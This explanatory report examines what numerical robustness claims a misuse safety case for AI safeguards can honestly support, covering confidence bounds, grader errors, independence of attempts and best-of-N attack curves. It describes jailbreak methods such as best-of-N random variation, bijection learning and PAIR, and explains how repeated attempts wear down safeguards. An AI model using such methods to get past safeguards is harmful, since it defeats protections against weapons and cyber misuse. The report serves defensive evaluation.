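# What Quantitative Robustness Claims a Misuse Safety Case Can Honestly Support

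## Misuse safety cases and the parts of a robustness claim

A misuse safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from deliberate misuse of an AI system stays below a stated level. The system's developer usually writes it for the people who decide on release, including the company's own management, an outside reviewer and, in some cases, a regulator. Someone might use a capable model to help make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, so developers use safeguards to stop users from getting harmful help, and test how well these work when people try to get around them. A quantitative robustness claim is a statement about the safeguards based on numbers from these tests, for example that fewer than 2% of attacks succeed, or that an attack takes at least 40 hours of skilled work.

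### The safety case format

The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) adopts this definition. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, scope, argument and evidence. The objectives define "safe enough", if possible with a number. In the paper's sample objective, the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds, such as who has access and which safeguards are running.

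The argument is a hierarchy, with the claim that the system meets its objective at the top. Below it are sub-claims that, if all true, make the top claim true, and each sub-claim rests on further sub-claims or on evidence. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a full claim tree for an imaginary developer. One of its lowest sub-claims is that the red team, the people who attack the system on the developer's behalf to find its weaknesses, are more competent on average than the novices who might misuse the system. If they are not, the test results are poor evidence about real attackers, and the top claim loses its support. Reviewers start by presuming that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

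The first formal safety cases appeared in the UK nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, regulators in industries like energy and transport had relied mostly on design rules. After a series of accidents, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of a whole system. The best-known of these accidents is the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform. The inquiry that followed made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*), and regulations requiring this came in 1992.

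Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers have tended to write theirs after training, from test results, whereas aerospace engineers develop the case alongside the design and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe because of the decisions its engineers made during development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", the profession's term for a safety case used to rubber-stamp a decision. Their criticism is especially relevant to robustness figures, which are test results and come late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which concerns training rather than misuse, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star"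 and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

### From weak models to dangerous ones

For a weak model, an inability argument can be enough. The developer tests whether the model can give serious help with, say, a weapon, and finds that it cannot. This argument needs no figures about safeguards.

It fails once the model can give that help. Clymer and colleagues imagine an assistant that, without safeguards, would give a would-be attacker meaningful uplift (an increase in the chance of causing harm), so the developer has to show that the safeguards bring the risk back down. Real companies have reached the same position. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* records that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and pointed to safeguards in response. Its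 author thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence of robustness, though not enough for a valid safety case, and that Google DeepMind had published almost none.

### Safeguards, and five steps for evaluating them

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts safeguards into three groups. The examples below come from the imaginary developer that Clymer and colleagues describe.

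- System safeguards keep a person who has access from getting harmful output. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline. Classifiers, which are separate models, screen each request and each response and block the harmful ones.
- Access safeguards keep dangerous people off the system. The developer checks customers' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the police.
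- Maintenance safeguards keep the others working. The developer pays for reports of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block, and retrains the model and classifiers on what comes in.

Other lists differ a little. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) includes filtering dangerous material out of the training data. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses that society needs its own protective measures alongside the technical ones.

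AISI's principles take the form of a five-step process for the developer:

1. State the requirements. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes the requirement that safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. It helps to name the attackers in question and any assumptions.
2. Set out a safeguards plan, which lists and describes the safeguards in the deployed system.
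3. Document the evidence that they are sufficient. This can include red-team results, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of it, or at least assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, write down why, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

These steps do not settle which number to measure or how low it has to be. AISI's later *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* takes up that question and points to the example of Clymer and colleagues, who measure how long it takes to evade the safeguards and feed the result into a model of expected harm. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* opens by noting that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare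 them across companies.

### What "our safeguards block 99% of attacks" leaves out

A complete robustness claim has six parts: the system and the date, the attack process, the attacker's budget, the event counted, the number with its confidence level, and the assumption that links the test to real attackers. "Our safeguards block 99% of attacks" gives only a number, and this example is only slightly exaggerated. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) use "refusal on 99% of jailbreak variants" as a sample claim and remark that developers who make such claims typically withhold both the jailbreaks and the scoring rules.

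**System and date.** A developer may have tested a training checkpoint, the version it launched, or the full product with its classifiers switched on, and the results can differ greatly. Customers may also get the same model with different safeguards depending on how they access it, so GovAI wants a separate report for each major deployment. The date matters because safeguards change. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours, so a figure measured in January would describe a system no longer in use by March.

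The **attack process** consists of the people or programs that generate the attacks in a test, along with their tools, information and rules. A model trained to resist last year's public jailbreaks will easily reach 99% robustness when a developer replays them, but the same figure against skilled people with a month to prepare would be impressive.

**Budget.** Here the sentence misleads most. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked at a study that reported a success rate of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 tries at each harmful request and the second had one. As they point out, if a single try at a request works 1% of the time, then the chance that at least one of 392 tries works is

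1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

So safeguards that block 99% of attempts on a request may still give way, almost certainly, to someone who tries a few hundred times. (The sum assumes that each try has the same fresh 1% chance. An average of 1% across many requests can also hide some that never succeed and a few that often do.)

**Event counted.** "Attacks" might mean attempts, or it might mean harmful requests on which at least one attempt succeeded. Either way, someone has to decide which requests to include and what counts as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Answering that question is acceptable, but it would count as a successful attack in a study using the set.

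**Linking assumption.** A safety case uses test results from a red team or a program to support a claim about other people, who will later use their own methods. This requires an assumption that connects the two groups, which is usually the part of the claim with the least evidence.

With all six parts in place, and with invented details, the sentence might read:

> On 3 March 2026 we tested version 4.1 of our assistant, as sold to business customers, with all classifiers running. We drew 1,000 attack prompts at random from a large pool that an outside red team had written in February without access to the system. We sent each prompt once, in a new session. Two trained graders counted a success whenever the response gave substantial help with the prohibited request. Ten attempts succeeded. We are 95% confident that fewer than 1.7% of single attempts from this pool succeed. The figure applies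 to real attackers only if their prompts are no better than the red team's and they do not retry or adjust after a refusal.

The last sentence is a major concession, because real attackers retry. The original sentence had the same limitation, but its readers had no way to see it.

### Confidence and independence

Ten successes in 1,000 attempts is a rate of 1%, and the 1.7% upper bound allows for luck. If the true success rate were 1.7%, a test of this size would still produce ten or fewer successes about one time in twenty, and at higher true rates that would happen less often. The developer can therefore rule out rates above 1.7% at the 95% confidence level. This means that over many tests, bounds calculated this way are too low at most one time in twenty, not that this particular system has a 95% chance of being below the bound. A test with no successes still leaves an upper bound above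 zero, roughly three divided by the number of trials (the rule of three).

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one attempt does not change the odds for the next, as with coin tosses. Random draws from a large pool are nearly independent. Red-team attempts often are not, because people who find something that works will use it again. Suppose the 1,000 attempts were ten rewordings of each of 100 ideas, and all ten successes came from the same idea. In effect, the developer has tested 100 ideas and seen one work, so the upper bound rises from 1.7% to about 4.7%.

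Confidence levels cover the luck of the draw and no other source of error. Chouldechova and colleagues care more about systematic mistakes, especially those of the grader, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. For single attempts they give the relation

measured rate = (TPR × true rate) + (FPR × (1 − true rate)),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. A grader that misses half of the real successes and makes no other mistakes will turn a true rate of 2% into a measured 1%, and a larger sample will only make the developer more certain of the wrong figure. A good overall accuracy score is no protection. In one of their examples two systems have the same true rate of 50%, the grader is right 80% of the time on both, and the measured rates come out at 46% and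 60%.

### Bounds, curves and cost thresholds

An upper bound is the highest success rate still compatible with the test results, at a stated confidence level and under stated assumptions. For example, a developer might claim "with 95% confidence, fewer than 1.7% of single attempts from this pool succeed." The bound applies to the attack process and budget used in the test, so the developer needs further evidence to make a claim about a larger budget.

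A curve can be used to extrapolate from the numbers of attempts tested to larger numbers. It usually plots ASR@N, the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. A hypothetical claim might read, "Our attack program succeeded on 2% of 200 requests within 10 attempts, on 5% within 100 and on 11% within 1,000, so we expect about 24% within 10,000." Nobody has made the 10,000 attempts, so the last figure depends on the trend continuing. A confidence level calculated from the first three figures does not account for the possibility that the trend changes.

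A cost threshold is a claim that a stated kind of attacker must spend at least a given amount of time or money to succeed. An example is "A novice working alone needs at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak", where a universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. A safety case needs this minimum, which is easy to confuse with the maximum that a successful attack establishes. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers broke two models for under $300 each, which shows only that an attack on either costs no more than that. The main evidence for a minimum is that capable people spent the stated amount and failed, and a single success with less time or money would refute the claim.

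### Honest claims

An honest claim is the strongest one that its evidence supports, with its assumptions stated. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a similar idea, "right-scaling the claim," which means limiting a conclusion to what the accessible evidence supports. They say that if a developer cannot show the evidence for a claim even to a confidential reviewer, the claim may stay in a paper as background but cannot support the conclusion that a model is below a risk threshold. In their hypothetical submission, the developer reports 90 days of monitoring without an escalating incident and labels this as context that does not justify release.

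A claim can also be too weak. The developer with ten successes in 1,000 random draws could truthfully say that the success rate is "below 5%", but the data support a tighter bound. It could not say that novices are unable to get help from the system, because the test included no novices and no second tries. To get closer to that conclusion, it would have to test people who keep trying and show that they are at least as good at getting help from the system as the attackers it is worried about.

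## What a test set with few or no successful attacks shows

Suppose a developer sends 520 attack prompts to its assistant and none of them works. (AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that researchers often use, has this many.) If one attempt in a thousand worked, all 520 would still fail 59% of the time. But a clean result does make high success rates implausible, and the developer can calculate which rates it rules out.

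### From no successes to an upper bound

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out in a medical journal in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who wanted to estimate how common a complication might be when they had never seen it. The approximation works well for samples larger than about 30. For 520 attempts with no successes, the exact formula, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520), gives 0.57%, or one in 174.

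When a few attacks succeed, the usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which also gives the 1.7% bound for ten successes in 1,000 attempts. One success in 520 attempts gives a bound of 0.91%, and two give about 1.2%. A developer should state whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which raises the bound for 520 attempts with no successes from 0.57% to 0.71%.

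A rate of 0.57% sounds low. But someone who makes 200 independent attempts at that rate has a good chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.0057)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.68.

After 520 attempts the chance is 95%, which follows directly from how the bound is defined. The same is true of a clean test of any size. It cannot exclude, at the 95% level, a rate at which an attacker who tries as often as the testers did would almost certainly succeed. (This again assumes the same fresh chance on every attempt.)

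The bound is the highest rate the data plausibly allow, so it is a poor best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several rule-of-three bounds. The product of three 95% bounds, for example, is not itself a 95% bound.

### Very low rates

Some misuse claims concern events much rarer than one in 174. To show that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, a test needs about three million attempts with no successes.

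Aircraft engineers ran into this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. That is less extravagant than it sounds: across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it still leaves roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what engineers could conclude about software that had run for some time without failing. They used a Bayesian method, which starts from an observer's beliefs before the test and updates them with the results. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, t₀ hours of clean operation make the chance of surviving a further t hours

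t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours without one is only 50%. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, a system must first run that long in testing without failing.

The same formula applies, at least approximately, to attack attempts. After 520 failed attempts, the chance that at least one of the next 200 succeeds is 200/720, or 28%. The earlier figure of 68% was based on the highest success rate that a test with no successful attacks could not rule out, while this one is an average over all possible rates, weighted by how well each fits the result. A developer could defend either number, but neither supports a claim that persistent attackers will fail.

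In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait was more than a million years with one machine and 114 years with 10,000 machines running in parallel.

Engineers could escape this only if they had strong reasons for confidence before testing. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants even odds of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start. Repairs cause a related difficulty, because a fix may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in the fix except another long period without failure. This matters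 for safeguards because developers patch them all the time. A developer who finds a jailbreak, retrains the classifier and reruns the old prompts has tested the new classifier only on known attacks.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers because they can send prompts quickly and in parallel. Butler and Finelli allowed that testers can measure very low failure rates in a system that receives few inputs in real use if they can run each input much faster than real time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. Doubts about the test itself then matter more, including whether the program that checks each result is trustworthy. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends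 on the system, the evidence available and the money for testing.

### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to AI safety tests. The paper compares two hypotheses about a model: its harm rate is either at some elevated level p, or at half that level, which counts as acceptable. The harm rate here is the share of test prompts that produce a harmful response. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the likelihood ratio is

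[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result from the worse model divided by the probability of a clean result from the better model. Multiplying the prior odds that the tested model is the worse one by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio near 1 means the test gives almost no evidence about which model was tested.

With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.07. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should, after a clean result, lower the chance of the worse one from 50% to about 7%. With an elevated rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the chance falls only to 44%. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because even the worse model would usually have passed.

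Kaur also tabulates how often a model with a given harm rate would pass a test by producing no harmful responses, and calls this the false-certification probability.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
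| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance of passing a test of 520 prompts. The chance that a model that passed has this harm rate is a different figure, because it also depends on how common such models are.

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. The paper calculates how many clean, independent prompts are needed to support each of several claims.

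| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound on the harm rate | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| Odds of elevated risk fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
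| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

At a rate of one in 100, existing public test sets can support every claim in the table. At one in 1,000, the largest can support only the upper bound and the claim that the odds were halved. At lower rates, even the largest can support only the upper bound.

Which row applies depends on the stakes. Kaur multiplies the prior odds that the model is unsafe by how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. The likelihood ratio must be no higher than 1 divided by that product. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks a wrong release is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less, which is the bottom row.

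Reading the calculation in the other direction gives a harm rate below which testing is no longer informative. If a developer can run at most N independent prompts and wants a clean result to at least halve the odds, the harm rate in question must be above roughly

0.69 / (0.5 × N).

For 100,000 prompts, this rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, no test of feasible size can provide the required evidence, however varied its prompts. Kaur argues that the developer should seek another kind of evidence rather than a larger test set.

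The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges. The harm rates are assumptions, so the paper does not establish that any real category of misuse falls below the boundary. The paper also compares a harm rate with half that rate, which affects the numbers slightly. Comparing the worse model with one that never fails would halve the sample sizes for changes in the odds, but a test that was too small by a factor of 100 would still be too small by a factor of 50. The tables are therefore most useful before a test, when a developer can still learn that 500 prompts will not support the claim it hopes to make.

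Kaur calculates that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with a single failure. Both results favour the better of the two models being compared, because the worse one would produce about five failures in such a test and the better one about two or three. The comparison concerns how often ordinary prompts cause harm. If a failure is a jailbreak that anyone can reproduce, it also shows that the safeguards can be beaten, however many other prompts cause no harm.

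### When a whole campaign is one trial

These calculations treat every prompt as a separate trial. That may be reasonable for a fixed list of prompts, but human red teamers read each refusal and adjust the next attempt, so their attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Kaur counts an entire campaign of this kind as one trial, even if the expert sends 100 prompts. A second trial requires a different person to start again without the first person's notes.

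The upper bounds become much weaker as a result. If ten independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a similar campaign succeeds is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. With five failed campaigns, it is 45%. A developer might describe the same ten campaigns as "5,000 attempts without a success" and report a bound of 0.06%. Counting attempts instead of campaigns would be the most damaging mistake in the calculation, and Kaur considers it the most likely way for developers to misuse the method in their own favour.

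A single campaign can still provide much more evidence than a single prompt. In Kaur's main example, a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence, at an elevated harm rate of 0.1%. The advantage depends on the gap between the two percentages. If the team would break acceptable models 85% of the time instead of 10%, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than one does in the main example. If it would break both kinds equally often, its failure would provide no evidence about which kind it faced.

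Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and real ones are hard to get. A developer can estimate how often its red team breaks unsafe models by giving the team a model with known weaknesses, but Kaur found that almost no developers report the result. How often the team breaks acceptable models is harder to measure, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. Without both figures, no one can calculate how strongly a red team's failure to find attacks supports the claim that a model is acceptable, since the team might have found nothing because the safeguards are strong or because the team is weak.

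### Related prompts

Fixed lists of prompts are often less independent than they look. Their writers tend to start from a modest number of templates and reword each one many times. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a family are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

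Even slight similarity within families makes the test less informative. With families of 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. With families of 25, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective number falls to 153. Using 153 in the formula for a clean test raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur cautions that this substitution is only a rough guide, since the design effect is an approximation about variances, and recommends the beta-binomial model, which includes the dependence directly and also raises the bound.

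The correction is especially hard to apply when no attacks succeed, because analysts estimate ρ by checking whether successes cluster in certain families. Without any successes, the developer has to use a value from another test or assume a high one. If the assumed value is 1, each family counts as a single prompt.

Sampling several responses per prompt creates similar confusion about what counts as a trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Counting each prompt as a trial gives a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Because users receive individual responses, the rate per response would have been closer to their experience, but it cannot be calculated from the published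 figures.

### Attacks outside the test

A bound from a clean test applies only to the distribution that the test prompts came from. If safeguards fail only on requests in one rare language and the test includes none, the test will find no successful attacks however large it is, but an attacker who writes in that language will succeed every time. More prompts from the same source would tighten the bound but wouldn't make it apply to that attacker. Littlewood and Strigini likewise required software test cases to be statistically representative of real use.

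Kaur tried to measure how far public test sets are from real use by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench (another common set, with 400 prompts) to 9,089 questions that ordinary users had sent to chatbots. On a numerical measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and less than 0.06 against the users' questions. The test sets therefore do not resemble ordinary traffic, as expected, because their writers meant them to resemble attacks. A misuse safety case needs a comparison with what real attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of such prompts, so that difference remains unmeasured.

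The problem exists even within a single kind of attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one published attack method in 36 different settings against three small open models, using 100 harmful requests. On Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81 requests, while 15 of the 36 settings succeeded on none. A tester who chose one of those 15 would have calculated an upper bound of 3%, which would have been correct for that setting but would not have applied to the attack in its other settings.

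Reporting the best setting is better, but it can still understate what an attacker who tries several settings would achieve. Maple and colleagues therefore propose reporting union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds.

| Attack method and model | Settings tested | Best single setting | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 43% |
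| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 100% |
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 93% |

They also propose measuring how untypical the best result is by subtracting the average rate from the best rate and dividing by the best rate. This measure is 0.80 for bijection learning on Mistral-7B, because the average setting succeeded on only 16% of requests.

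Some of the gap between the last two columns may come from repeated attempts rather than varied settings. Trying 36 settings means trying each request 36 times, and repeating the best setting 36 times might also have raised its success rate. The experiment does not separate the two effects. The distinction matters little to a defender, since attackers can do both. A developer who wants to claim robustness against a method, not just one setting of it, should list the settings it tried and report the combined result.

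### Successes that the grader misses

A clean result is also weaker if the grader misses successful attacks. If it recognises a share s of them, the developer has to divide the upper bound by s. A grader that misses a quarter of successful attacks raises a bound of 0.57% to about 0.76%. One that misses 90% raises it to 5.7%, and one that misses all of them leaves no bound.

When a grader wrongly marks an attack as successful, someone will usually read the response and notice. Missed successes are harder to catch because few developers read through thousands of apparent failures to look for them.

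The research organisation FAR.AI published an unusually detailed check of its automated grader in its technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The grader scores each response on how fully it complies with the harmful request, how relevant it is, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. A response counts as a success only if it passes a threshold on all three. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. Two people separately labelled a subset of these, and they mostly agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

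The grader agreed with the final human labels 89% of the time. It wrongly reported a success for 8 of 354 failed attacks, or 2.3%, and missed 58 of 246 real successes, or 23.6%. The miss rate ranged from 11% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology.

The grader may have missed a larger share of successes across the full set of tests. Two-thirds of the sample came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and FAR.AI balanced that part so that the grader had accepted about half of the responses and rejected the rest. Of the 206 responses the grader had rejected, 58 (28%) were real successes. If the grader rejected 80% of responses in a full run, and 28% of those were again real successes, it would miss more than half of all successes. A balanced sample is good for finding both types of error, but its miss rate does not apply directly to a run with a different balance.

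FAR.AI asked reviewers to relabel the 84 responses on which the grader and the first human label disagreed, without showing them either verdict. The reviewers changed 18 of the labels, all in the grader's favour. This is a sensible way to catch human mistakes, but it could only increase the agreement, because nobody rechecked the responses on which the person and the grader agreed, where both might have been wrong.

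The validation provides almost no information about how often the grader misses successful attacks on the robust models. The remaining 200 responses came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, against which attacks had rarely succeeded in early runs. After the second round, none of these responses counted as a real success, so the grader's miss rate on these two models is unknown. The first round had found five successes against GPT-5.5, all of which the grader had missed, but the reviewers later reclassified all five as failures. The validation did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models for which the main results report no universal jailbreaks.

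Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have missed jailbreaks, but say the error rates across models show that this does not affect the ranking. The data support this for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had miss rates of 23% and 25%. The robust models have no miss rate to compare. The large gap between the two pairs probably reflects a real difference, because Grok and Gemini together yielded hundreds of universal jailbreaks. The claim that the robust models had exactly none is less certain, as are the dollar figures that FAR.AI derives from it.

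The grader's misses matter more because FAR.AI counts an attack as a universal jailbreak only if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a subject area. With the measured error rates, an attack that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, below the threshold. In biology, where the grader missed a third of successes, even an attack that always worked would average 67%. The misses cannot have been spread that evenly, because the grader did pass ten biological jailbreaks against Grok 4.3. Strong attacks may produce answers that are easier to recognise. Still, a finding of "no universal jailbreak found" depends partly on the grader's sensitivity, so a developer using such a result should report how many attacks came close to the threshold.

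A grader can also give different verdicts on the same response, because many graders are language models with some randomness in their output. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) graded attacks ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts agreed. Measured success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict, and the difference disappeared when they removed the grader's randomness. The test was small, with ten prompts in at least some configurations, but it shows that an unreported setting can change the measured success rate. Monteuuis and colleagues want unanimous verdicts because unanimity makes claims about attacks more reliable. In a safety case, the same rule would favour the developer, because a harmful response would count as a failed attack even if nine of ten verdicts flagged it.

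### Comparing success rates

A safety case often relies on a comparison, such as a claim that a new model is more robust than the developer's last one or a competitor's model already on sale. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates seldom support such claims. They distinguish the measured rate from the quantity it is supposed to estimate, which is how often some type of attack would succeed on some population of harmful requests. Similarly, a medical trial measures how many of its own patients survived, but doctors want to know about future patients.

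They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the quantities being estimated to be comparable. Studies of jailbreaks often compare the best of many attempts with a single attempt, which is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The researchers sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, also over about 50 attempts. The two studies used different graders, so even these numbers are not strictly comparable, but repetition alone may explain much of the jailbreaks' apparent success.

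The other condition is measurement validity, which means that the test must measure what it claims to. The requests must be ones that the system should refuse. One study reported success rates above 80% on a published set of ten "political activities" requests as evidence of weak safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the ten clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

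The grader also has to make similar mistakes on every system. Using the same grader does not guarantee this, because models refuse in different ways. Another team noticed that its graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

Success rates become comparable when testers do the following:

- define which attackers, requests and responses they mean before starting;
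- give every system the same number of attempts and the same rule for combining them;
- check that answering each request would really be a violation;
- measure the grader's errors separately for each system and type of attack, and correct for any differences.

Most published results cannot be corrected afterwards, because that requires detailed records of individual attempts. A developer comparing two of its own models has an easier task, because it can run the same test on both on the same day.

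Comparing two models with low harm rates takes a large test. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 independent prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%, so a developer who halved the success rate of attacks in this way would usually find no statistically significant difference. For the same reason, finding no significant difference between two versions is weak evidence that an update left the safeguards intact.

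## Curves that predict success at larger numbers of attempts

Testers usually stop after a few hundred or a few thousand attempts at each harmful request, but an attacker with a script can keep going. ASR@N is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Developers extend its curve to larger N to estimate what the attacker would achieve.

### Why one attempt says little about thousands

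How quickly ASR@N grows with N depends on how success rates vary across requests, and especially on how many requests have rates close to zero. For example, two systems can both have a 1% success rate on single attempts. If every request to the first system has the same 1% chance on each attempt, ASR@N is 63% after 100 attempts and almost 100% after 1,000. If one request in 100 to the second system always succeeds and the others never do, ASR@N stays at 1% for any number of attempts.

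An attack that does better on the first attempt can therefore do worse over many, so a developer who tests each attack only once may misjudge which is the greater threat. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested several automated attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with 159 requests from HarmBench. An attack that relied on a specially trained model did better on the first attempt than one that made random changes to the text. By the 15th attempt the random attack was ahead, and within 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other.

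### The first power law

Forecasts of this kind go back to *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which made up to 10,000 randomly varied attempts at each of 159 requests. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, this method succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. Sending each request once, unaltered, succeeded on 0.6%.

Across many models, their results roughly followed a power law:

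−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b),

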